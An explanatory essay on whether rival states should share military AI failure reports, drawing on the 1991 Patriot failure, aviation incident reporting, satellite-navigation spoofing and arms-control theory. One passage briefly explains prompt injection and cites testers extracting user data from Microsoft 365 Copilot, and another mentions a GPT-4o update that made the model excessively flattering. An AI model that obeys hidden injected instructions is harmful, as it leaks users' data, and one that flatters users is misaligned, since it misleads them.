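# Sharing military AI failure reports with an adversary that could exploit them

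## What a military AI failure report contains and what it tells a rival

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out objects in drone video, steer uncrewed vehicles and advise commanders. These systems fail, sometimes without being attacked, and the force that runs them can learn from each failure which things the system confused and under what conditions. A failure report records an accident, a near miss or a known weakness, with some account of the conditions, cause and remedy. Rival states have a reason to exchange these reports, since a malfunction on either side could kill people or start a fight that neither wanted. They also have a reason to keep them secret, because an adversary could use an account of how a weapon fails to make it fail.

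A state that holds failure reports can exchange them with a rival, withhold them, or share only some of their content. The best choice depends on how much a report helps an attacker, whether the owner fixes the flaw (or the rival finds it independently) before anyone exploits it, whether the sender benefits if the rival has fewer accidents, and whether the rival would report truthfully in return. No standing exchange of military AI failure data between rivals is publicly known, so most of the evidence comes from analogies with civil aviation, software security and the published failures of older weapons.

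### Accidents, near misses and attacks

An accident is an event in which a system causes harm that its operators did not intend. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. Engineers try to identify a failure mode from both, meaning a repeatable way in which the system goes wrong under stated conditions. An incident notification contains much less than a failure report. In it, one side tells the other that an event happened and that nobody intended it, but leaves out the technical cause. An incident channel like the one the United States and China discussed in 2026 could use notifications alone.

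Civilian definitions are similar to these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses those of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

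This definition fits weapons badly, since a missile that works as designed also injures people and damages property. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft US defence bill of May 2026, suits armed forces better. It defines a "covered AI incident" as unintended harm, operation outside approved guardrails, or a material loss of performance in real or realistic conditions. It also includes near misses, where a system's behaviour could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm. The clause on lost performance matters most for defensive weapons, because their worst failure may be not acting at all.

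Military AI can fail without enemy interference. A machine-learning system tends to make mistakes in situations its training examples left out, so a classifier trained to recognize vehicles in desert footage may go wrong over snow. An iced-up lens or a radar that has drifted out of calibration can give bad readings to software that is working correctly. Operators may also stop checking a system after seeing it get the answer right many times.

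An enemy can also cause failures. Spoofing feeds a system false signals or appearances so that it misjudges what it senses. Examples include a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal and a decoy that gives off heat like a tank. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, and a large research literature covers how to make one. Civilian AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, have a similar weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In one example that Ezell and colleagues cite, security testers used such an email to extract sensitive user information from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

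Accidents and attacks can depend on the same weakness in a system. Ezell and colleagues trace an incident back from an error in how the agent handled its task, to the context that triggered the error, to the features of the system that made it possible. In a prompt injection, the hostile text is part of the context, while the developer's failure to filter inputs is part of the system and remains after the hostile text is removed. Quite often, an attacker only has to create on purpose a context that could have arisen by chance, so an honest report of an accident can interest someone planning an attack.

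### Six layers of a report

It helps to divide a failure report into layers, because a sender can hand over some and keep the others.

| Layer | What it offers safety engineers | What it offers an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That something happened | A reason to check similar systems | Confirmation that the system is in use and can fail |
| The harm | A sense of how urgent the problem is | An estimate of what a repeat would achieve |
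| The conditions | A way to avoid the failure before any repair exists | A recipe, if the attacker can bring the conditions about |
| The technical cause | The means to write a repair and to look for the same flaw elsewhere | A basis for predicting failures that nobody has yet seen |
| The repair and its date | A remedy to copy or adapt | The length of time for which the flaw stays open, and a sign of when to stop trying |
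| The test data | A way to reproduce the failure and check the repair | Material for rehearsing an attack, and measurements of how well the system performs |

In the table, the value of information to an operator and its value to an attacker do not increase at the same rate. News of an event is worth little to either, and test data is worth a good deal to both. The conditions of a failure are awkward to share because they are what an operator most needs to know when using the system, but they are often just a number or a type of weather, which an attacker can use without understanding the software.

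Civilian practice already separates some of this material. Ezell and colleagues base their recommendations on activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools. They would put part of this in the incident report and have developers and deployers keep other parts and provide them when investigators ask. They note that existing AI incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive items such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, which could show how a prompt injection succeeded. Sensitivity therefore leaves the public record thinnest on technical causes, even when no enemy state is involved.

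### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air-defence unit assigned to protect the air base there, did not engage the missile. The fullest public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). The case is good evidence of what the parts of a failure report are worth, but it shows little about how a trained model goes wrong, because the Patriot ran conventional software, with no machine learning, on a computer of 1970s design.

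The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours in one place to escape detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries ran for days in one place and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5.

The technical cause was an error in arithmetic. Once the radar had detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to work out where it should appear next. The system then processed only what it found inside that patch of sky, called the range gate. The clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and the computer had to convert the count into a real number with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact finite form in binary, much as one third has none in decimal, so each conversion lost a little. The loss comes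 to roughly a tenth of a millionth of a second per tick, and it grows in proportion to the count. GAO set out the effect on the range gate for a range of running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

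Each distance is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, about 2,000 metres a second. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of running, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army received a warning from Israel two weeks before the failure. Israel also operated Patriots, and its commanders used data recorders on them. American commanders had portable recorders but declined to use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 consecutive hours of operation. Officials there thought Israel's usage was atypical, but they still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not work out that a 20 percent shift after 8 hours meant a 50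 percent shift after 20.

On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that very long run times could shift the range gate, and told them a software change was on its way. It didn't specify how long "very long" was, because officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. The Army attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange transport in wartime.

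That message gave crews notice of a problem, a hint of its cause and a promise of a repair. It was vague on the conditions, the only one of the six layers that a crew could have acted on at once. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a crew that knew the 20-hour figure could have kept its battery working without new software.

The same figure would have been useful to Iraq. A missile force that knew it could have watched for batteries that stayed switched on, or launched often enough to discourage crews from switching them off. (Nothing in GAO's account indicates that Iraq knew of the fault.) The technical cause would have been less useful to an attacker. The details of 24-bit conversion, which the programmers needed to write the correction, would have added little to such a plan except that faster targets suffer a larger shift.

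How useful the Patriot details were to a rival depended as much on timing as on content. The flaw remained at Dhahran for ten days after the Army released a remedy, so a reader who knew only the release date would have thought it fixed. The details also became public at different times. Iraq could learn of the strike without any American report. In May 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* relayed Army investigators' conclusion that a computer failure had paralysed the system, along with a count of 97 wounded. GAO released the arithmetic and the table of errors on 27 February 1992, a year and a day after the corrected software arrived. By then the details could do little harm to a battery that had the correction. Other engineers could still learn from them to test a system for longer than its designers expect anyone to run it, and the Army later carried out an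 endurance test of this kind.

A report on a machine-learning system would probably give a weaker account of the cause. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes, each harmless alone, had together caused the problem. A military developer in the same position might know exactly when its model fails but have only a hypothesis about why. Its report would then rely more on the conditions and the test data, two of the layers most useful to an attacker.

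### Who collects such reports in the United States

In November 2023 the Pentagon published a responsible AI toolkit that listed about 70 tools, including an AI Incident Repository, a "collection of AI incidents and failures" for officials to review and use to improve later development. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* reported that the repository was still under construction and not yet available to staff, and that the toolkit linked instead to a public database of mostly civilian cases, such as autonomous vehicles hitting pedestrians. Two and a half years later, the law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents or vulnerability reports.

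The House Armed Services Committee's draft would create a reporting system for the Defense Department. Under section 1501, a designated official would receive reports of AI incidents and AI vulnerabilities (exploitable weaknesses, whether or not they have led to an incident), look for recurring failure modes and issue alerts. If a problem calls for a department-wide response, the department would have to write a correction plan and prove that any mitigation in the plan is in place before the system continues operating. The draft also provides for access to logs, system data and model information, which are the inner layers of a report.

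Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. Wiley's lawyers noticed that the protection bars retaliation only "on the basis of that report alone". They also thought contractors might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if broad reporting duties followed.

The annual report to Congress is the provision that would most interest a rival. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary of defense would have to report the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, significant trends and corrective actions in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. If those reports became public, a foreign government could read an outline of American military AI failures without sharing anything in return.

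None of this was law at the last available report. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and the bill includes the AI reporting programme, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. A motion to open debate on the Senate's own bill had failed on 14 July. In *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, a newspaper column of 28 November, Huber (2026) wrote that Congress was still negotiating the final version. The programme will become law only if that version includes it.

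Reports required by law can still omit the details that make them useful. The Pentagon has long required its units to log cyber incidents in a central system, but GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) found the data incomplete. According to The Record's *Majority of DOD cyber incident reports are incomplete, GAO finds*, 91 percent of reports filed between 2015 and 2021 lacked the date of discovery and 68 percent omitted how the attack arrived. The form was partly to blame. The department's manual calls for 46 fields, but the system made only 13 compulsory. System weaknesses and operational impact were optional, and there was no field for the root cause. These were cyber incidents, not AI failures, but an AI reporting programme with the same gaps would leave the Pentagon little to tell its own engineers about causes, let alone a rival's.

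## The view that rivals should exchange failure reports

The case for telling a rival about failures begins with the fact that a strong military may deter an attack but cannot prevent accidents caused by a rival's faulty software. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expected complex new technologies to cause accidents in the armed forces that adopted them, and he thought other countries would probably set lower safety standards than the United States and spend less on meeting them. Since an accident abroad could also harm Americans, he wanted Washington to help its opponents keep control of their own systems.

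### How a malfunction could start a fight

Suppose an uncrewed boat fires on a foreign patrol vessel in disputed waters. The vessel's government must decide whether its rival ordered the shot, perhaps before anyone has examined the boat's software. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss this problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). A human crew can follow a loose instruction, such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. An autonomous system follows its programming even when its commander would no longer want it to, so it can do something unintended without malfunctioning. If it has lost its radio link, its owner cannot call it back. Even a drone that strays over a border without killing anyone can raise tensions.

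No publicly known war began this way, but Horowitz and Scharre point to escalatory incidents involving drones in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. They also note that governments already find it hard to tell whether a rival's human commanders are acting on orders, and that autonomy would make this harder.

A good explanation might persuade the government that was fired on not to retaliate. But the boat's owner can't just call the shot a malfunction, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. Armed forces also tend to assume the worst of each other, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim of malfunction is more credible if the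 owner has already disclosed the weakness behind it. For example, the boat's owner might have reported months earlier that its classifier mistook patrol vessels for practice targets in heavy fog. If the shooting then happened in such fog, the explanation would match a report the owner wrote before it needed an excuse.

Disclosing a weakness in advance only helps if the owner already knows about it, and a government planning an attack could first disclose a weakness to use as an excuse. The disclosure would also have to be fairly specific. A statement that the boat sometimes fires by mistake would fit any incident, so it would not help explain a particular one. To be believed later, the owner would have to reveal which conditions cause the failure, even though an attacker could exploit them.

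### What pooled experience would add

Each side could also learn from an exchange about failures it has not yet seen. Suppose a failure has a fixed chance *p* of appearing on any one mission. The chance that a force sees it at least once in *n* missions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure appears once in 1,000 missions, a force that flies 500 missions has a 39 percent chance of seeing it. If a rival flies another 500 and reports what it finds, the force's chance of learning about the failure rises to 63 percent. For a failure that appears once in 10,000 missions, pooling reports raises the chance from about 5 percent to about 10 percent.

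The calculation assumes that both fleets have the same flaw. That was true of the Patriot in 1991, when Israeli recordings revealed a fault that American batteries shared. The United States and China are less likely to share flaws, because they build their military systems separately and train them on different data. A rival's report would be most useful when the failure comes from something the two sides have in common, such as the way people use machines.

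For example, in 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship near Singapore, killing 10 sailors. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) attributes the accident partly to new touchscreen controls and to the crew's confusion about their settings. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, published its report on the collision in 2019. Any navy considering touchscreens for a ship's bridge could learn from that report, even if its own software was different.

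Near misses would give both sides many more cases to study. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries. It cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. These larger numbers allow statistical analysis that would be unreliable with accidents alone, according to the chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting*.

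### What supporters have proposed

Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The older agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies, set out ways for ships to communicate, and provided for regular consultations. The new one would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around foreign forces, especially in the air and at sea. It could also provide for consultations between armed forces, information-sharing about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps a hotline for incidents in progress.

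This agreement would require much less than an exchange of failure reports. A state might have to answer questions about what its drone did, but not explain the technical cause. Horowitz and Scharre presented the agreement as an idea for further study and did not specifically advocate it. It belongs to a wider set of confidence-building measures, which states use to make war by accident or misunderstanding less likely.

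They concentrated on behaviour because a foreign navy can watch whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance but cannot inspect the boat's code from outside. Similarly, the navy could not easily tell whether the sender of a failure report had left something out. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that a state could describe its procedures for testing military AI but withhold the technical details, partly because a rival that tested better might field more reliable weapons.

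Rules of behaviour have a mixed record. Horowitz and Scharre cite the perceived success of the 1972 agreement in reducing the risk of accidental escalation. But incidents between US and Chinese forces continued after the two countries signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014. Consultation also requires both sides to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

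A proposal from a workshop that Shoker and colleagues wrote up in 2023 came closer to an exchange of technical information. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held the workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It would possibly focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour.

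They left the hardest design questions open: which behaviours would count as an incident, why a party would join, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting intellectual property and users' privacy. Shoker and colleagues list methods that other industries use, including anonymised data, trusted third parties, access controls, non-disclosure agreements and security audits. A company can enforce a non-disclosure agreement in court, but a government would have no comparable remedy if a rival misused its report about a weapon.

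In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues proposed exchanging findings from model evaluations and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. The participants would be the states that had signed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative. China had not signed it and had put forward its own initiative, so the plan would have left out the rival that most concerns Washington. Shoker and colleagues also observe that even allies are sometimes reluctant to share information that could reveal how a military system works.

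In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Imbrie and Kania saw good reasons for the United States, China and Russia to work together on making military AI safer, since this could reduce accidents and miscalculation. They also warned that it could help competitors deploy such systems faster and more effectively, and they wanted governments to weigh these effects before choosing what to work on. Danzig went further and called for "agreed reporting systems" with opponents, alongside shared controls and common contingency plans, but the summary of Danzig's report does not define what the two sides would report.

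Chinese writers have made similar suggestions. Horowitz and Scharre cite an article of February 2020 in which Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, supported confidence-building measures with the United States on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as his example. A more detailed version comes from Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, wants a channel with a narrow purpose, which is to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has caused it by spoofing. The two sides would use a short template covering:

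- the time window of the incident and the sector affected
- how confident the sender is about who or what was responsible
- any signs of spoofing
- what the sender has done to contain the problem

Most of this is incident notification. The entry on spoofing goes a little further, because a state that reports signs of spoofing also reveals that it can detect them, and perhaps that the spoofing worked. Qi thinks the two countries might later share limited information about testing and algorithmic safety.

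*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a one-page outline for civilian systems, comes closest to a full exchange. Each government would report a serious incident within 48 hours, such as one that caused losses above $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The report would describe the failure and the follow-up measures, and include a document describing the model. A group of developers from both countries would review it. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, so either government could leave out anything it considered too sensitive.

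Even the most ambitious supporters of these proposals call only for notification, consultation, sharing test results among friendly states, or exchanges about civilian models. None of the proposals would have rival armed forces give each other full technical reports on their AI weapons.

Greater openness about dangerous technology has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, runs separate incident-reporting systems for civilian nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The Pentagon has also disclosed accidents involving nuclear weapons. In 1981 it released an official list of 32, according to *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022). The Pentagon called the list comprehensive, but details of hundreds more accidents emerged after the Cold War.

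### How countries investigate air accidents together

Civil aviation is the best working model for supporters, because countries that distrust each other already investigate crashes together. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex.

The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Suppose an airliner designed and built in France, and registered and operated in China, crashes in India. India must notify both countries, and each may appoint an accredited representative. The representatives can visit the crash site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, take part in reading the flight recorders, and receive copies of relevant documents. A country whose citizens died may also send an expert, who has fewer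 rights.

India would send the other countries a preliminary report within 30 days. Later it would give them a draft of the final report and 60 days to comment. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. If India recommended a safety measure to France, France would have 90 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendation or why it was not acting on it.

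Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers would have a reason to hide their mistakes if investigators could use their answers to punish them. Courts can still decide who was responsible, but only in separate proceedings, and the annex restricts their use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements.

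The system has brought Americans and Chinese into the same investigation. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators travelled to China to assist. The annex entitles the country that designed and built an aircraft to do this. Three years after the crash, China had still not published a final report, and the annex could not make it do so.

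### Near misses and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

Annex 13 is mostly useful after something has gone badly wrong. The United States also has a system for learning from less serious events, and it grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. The pilots thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown for a later part of the approach. The controller assumed they would stay high enough to clear the ground until they reached that part. The plane hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

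About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance for the same approach to Dulles and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Connell (2004) describes deaths as especially tragic when an investigation finds that someone could have prevented them.

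The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. Analysts read it and may telephone the pilot for more detail. They then remove identifying information and send the pilot back the part of the form with their name, stamped with the date. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. It also puts de-identified reports in a public database and discusses selected cases in a newsletter.

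The date stamp can protect the pilot from a penalty. If the pilot filed the report within 10 days and the FAA discovers the violation independently, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. The violation must have been inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. With these limits, the FAA gives up little punishment in return for information it would otherwise seldom receive.

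People have submitted more than two million reports to the system since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. In recent years, NASA has received roughly 100,000 a year.

### Whether reporting has prevented accidents

The evidence that ASRS has taught people about hazards is stronger than the evidence that it has reduced crashes. Wei and Heim conclude that the FAA's voluntary systems have succeeded as a means of learning, and that ASRS has produced safety information unavailable elsewhere. These conclusions don't establish how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

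American airline travel became safer, but reporting accounts for only part of the improvement. The FAA says the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint programme with the industry, helped cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The team studied accident and incident data to choose its safety measures, but during those years airlines also bought better aircraft and regulators wrote new rules. The Dulles crash encouraged the creation of ASRS, and it also helped prompt the FAA to require equipment on airliners that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. A drop in the number of aircraft flying into hills could be due to either change.

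The reports are also a poor measure of how often something happens. People choose whether to file them, and a pilot who wants protection from a penalty has a stronger reason to write than one who has noticed a badly lit taxiway. A rise in reports might mean more danger or more willingness to report. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* adds that many submissions only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find difficult to avoid, and that the money an organisation spends on reporting might do more good if spent directly on safety improvements.

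Evidence from other industries is somewhat firmer, but it concerns a different effect. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because having to report made companies more careful. A voluntary exchange between rival armed forces would not put the same pressure on them, because no authority above them could enforce reporting.

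Copying ASRS has also proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar system for near misses on American railways, which NASA also ran. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. These companies shared a country and a regulator, and they didn't have to worry that other companies would use their reports to sabotage them.

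### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Airlines compete for passengers but share an interest in safe flight. A crash can make people nervous about flying with any airline, and if two competitors own the same model of aircraft, a warning from one can save the other's passengers. An armed force may share a rival's interest in avoiding accidents during peacetime patrols, but in a war it would want the rival's weapons to fail.

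States have agreed to open civil crash sites to foreign investigators, but not military ones. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service, so Annex 13, which covers accident investigations, does not entitle China to inspect the wreckage of an American military drone.

The protections in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also don't address a state's fear that someone will exploit its weapon. NASA removes pilots' names from reports because pilots worry about punishment. But if a report describes a drone that loses its target in low sun, an adversary can exploit that flaw without knowing which squadron flew the drone. The promise of leniency would be hard to copy too, because no regulator could forgive a state's mistakes in return for a report.

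NASA's neutrality might be the easiest feature to copy. A third country or an international body could receive reports from both sides, look for common patterns, and issue general warnings. Each side would still have to trust the intermediary with details that its rival's intelligence services would try to steal.

Many industries avoid the problem by treating safety and security separately. Wei and Heim note that security incidents have generally gone to different regulators or reporting systems. People need to share safety hazards to learn from them, but sharing a security vulnerability is itself risky. They add that safety and security can overlap in AI. With military AI, where accidents and attacks can share a cause, this overlap may be normal.

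Some cybersecurity researchers have argued for an aviation-style reporting system, even though their field constantly deals with attackers. *Lesson-learning workstream*, a page on the website of the security researcher Adam Shostack, describes a voluntary scheme in which organisations would report successful attacks and near misses to a neutral party. Researchers and industry could then use the resulting database to learn which defences work. The participants would be defenders who face many of the same hackers. Two rival armed forces might also share an attacker, for example if a terrorist group were spoofing both of them, but usually each would be sending its reports to the attacker it feared most.

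### Reports of satellite-navigation spoofing

Civil aviation now has a case of sharing warnings that someone hostile can also read. In September 2023, crews flying over Iraq near the Iranian border began to report that false satellite signals had corrupted their navigation systems. Some had to ask air traffic controllers which way to fly, and one business jet nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission. OPSGROUP, an international association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, collected the accounts and published them so that other crews would know what to expect. It estimated that the number of affected flights worldwide rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to about 1,500 a day that August.

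The shared reports describe in detail where the spoofing happened and what it did in the cockpit, such as moving the aircraft's position on the map, changing its clock, or setting off a false warning to climb away from the ground. They also explain how crews recovered, for example by disconnecting the satellite receiver from other systems and navigating with radio beacons. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has issued public bulletins listing the affected regions and advising crews what to do. At a meeting in January 2024, the agency and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, agreed on the need to collect and share more data on interference.

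An operator of spoofing equipment could learn from such reports which effects reach the cockpit and how crews respond. Some of that information would be hard to get without them, particularly which faults persist after an aircraft leaves the area. But airliners broadcast their positions by unencrypted radio, so anyone with a cheap receiver can already see the basic result, when dozens of them suddenly appear to be in the wrong place.

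Publication also makes sense because much of the spoofing comes from armed forces near conflicts, who are targeting drones and missiles and affect airliners only incidentally. Thousands of crews from many countries may fly through the same region, and nobody could brief them all in secret. Crews can also use the advice immediately, before manufacturers have redesigned any equipment.

When an armed force discovers a weakness in its own AI, the people who most urgently need to know are its own operators and perhaps its allies, and it can warn them through classified channels. Telling a rival would add little to the safety of those operators and allies unless the rival had the same weakness or needed the information to interpret a future accident.

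## The view that failure reports should be withheld

An armed force may have to use its AI against a rival before engineers have fixed a known flaw, and a rival that knew about the flaw could exploit it. People who want to keep failure reports secret think this danger outweighs what the two sides might learn from each other about safety. For example, an uncrewed boat's classifier might mistake patrol vessels for practice targets in heavy fog. If the owner reports the flaw, the rival can keep its own ships away from the boat in fog. It could also wait for fog and lure the boat into firing on a neutral country's ship.

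A government cannot take back a failure report after sharing it. If relations get worse, it can expel inspectors or stop answering a hotline, but its rival will still know about the weakness. That knowledge stays useful until the government repairs the flaw or retires the system. In the meantime, the rival might pass the report to an ally, and the government might never find out. A government can still share a withheld report later, so officials who are unsure how dangerous a report is have a reason to wait.

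### What a rival could do with a known weakness

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines this danger in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts (track II dialogues). An expert might reveal something sensitive deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while discussing something else. If a country learned that the AI running another's critical infrastructure was not robust, it would know where to attack. Learning about a strength could also help a rival, which might respond to good AI-enabled cyber defence by investing in better attacks or competing in some other way.

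Guest and Williams also suggest that a state might act more boldly once it knows more about what its rival's AI can do. A government that doesn't know whether its rival's drones work in winter has to plan as if they do. A report that the drones cannot recognize vehicles in snow would remove that doubt and so reduce deterrence.

These arguments are hypothetical, and Guest and Williams do not describe a case in which an enemy exploited such a disclosure. They analyze only information that a government did not mean to release, and they leave open how to weigh the danger of disclosure against a lower risk of accidents. A failure report would be released deliberately, but the rival could use it in the same way.

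They do not conclude that rivals should avoid talking about safety, and they list less risky topics, including lessons from red teaming, possible routes to a catastrophic AI accident, and methods for detecting when a system is behaving abnormally. Experts can discuss these without naming a particular system that fails, so someone who wanted to withhold every failure report could still support the talks.

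### How reassurance can expose a state to attack

Arms control poses a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though military spending took up about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove this fear by giving inspectors enough access, but states often refuse because the inspectors would also learn other things. For example, a visit to confirm that a military base has no banned weapons could also show how to attack the base.

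In their model, one state might build new weapons and another watches it. The first state can stay closed, which leaves the second to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to monitoring by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or sending reports. A deal between them has to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating. Suppose an attempt to arm succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and everyone can see when it succeeds. If it has not succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. The attempt is therefore discovered with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). To deter cheating, this probability multiplied by the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance must at least equal the expected gain from cheating. (The full model also gives less weight to later periods.) If λ is 10 percent, the reward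 is worth 10 units and the expected gain is 4 units, then 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) must be at least 4, so the watcher must detect at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

The security requirement limits how much the watcher can learn. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, it reveals more that would help in a war, until the watcher would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose this happens once monitoring is good enough to detect half of all attempts. Any level between a third and a half would satisfy both states. But if it happens at a fifth, no level would work, and the states cannot make a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, the states in their model can always reach an agreement.

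Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have required, because it feared revealing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each country could count through espionage. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had disarmed and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

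The trade-off is most severe for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian products, and for states that keep them at secret military sites. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Military AI resembles cyber weapons in many ways. It is mostly software, its owner can change it quickly, and it often uses the same methods as commercial products.

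Written disclosures can also reveal more than a state intends. Coe and Vaynman warn that "voluntary reports may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". A navy that reports a failure in its boat's fog classifier might also reveal where the boat patrols and what it is looking for.

Adversaries can fail to agree for other reasons. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that whether two governments can share information safely matters only once both are open to a deal in principle. Fear of exposure could explain why a willing government refuses to exchange failure reports, but some governments may not want to cooperate at all.

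### How failure reports differ from arms inspections

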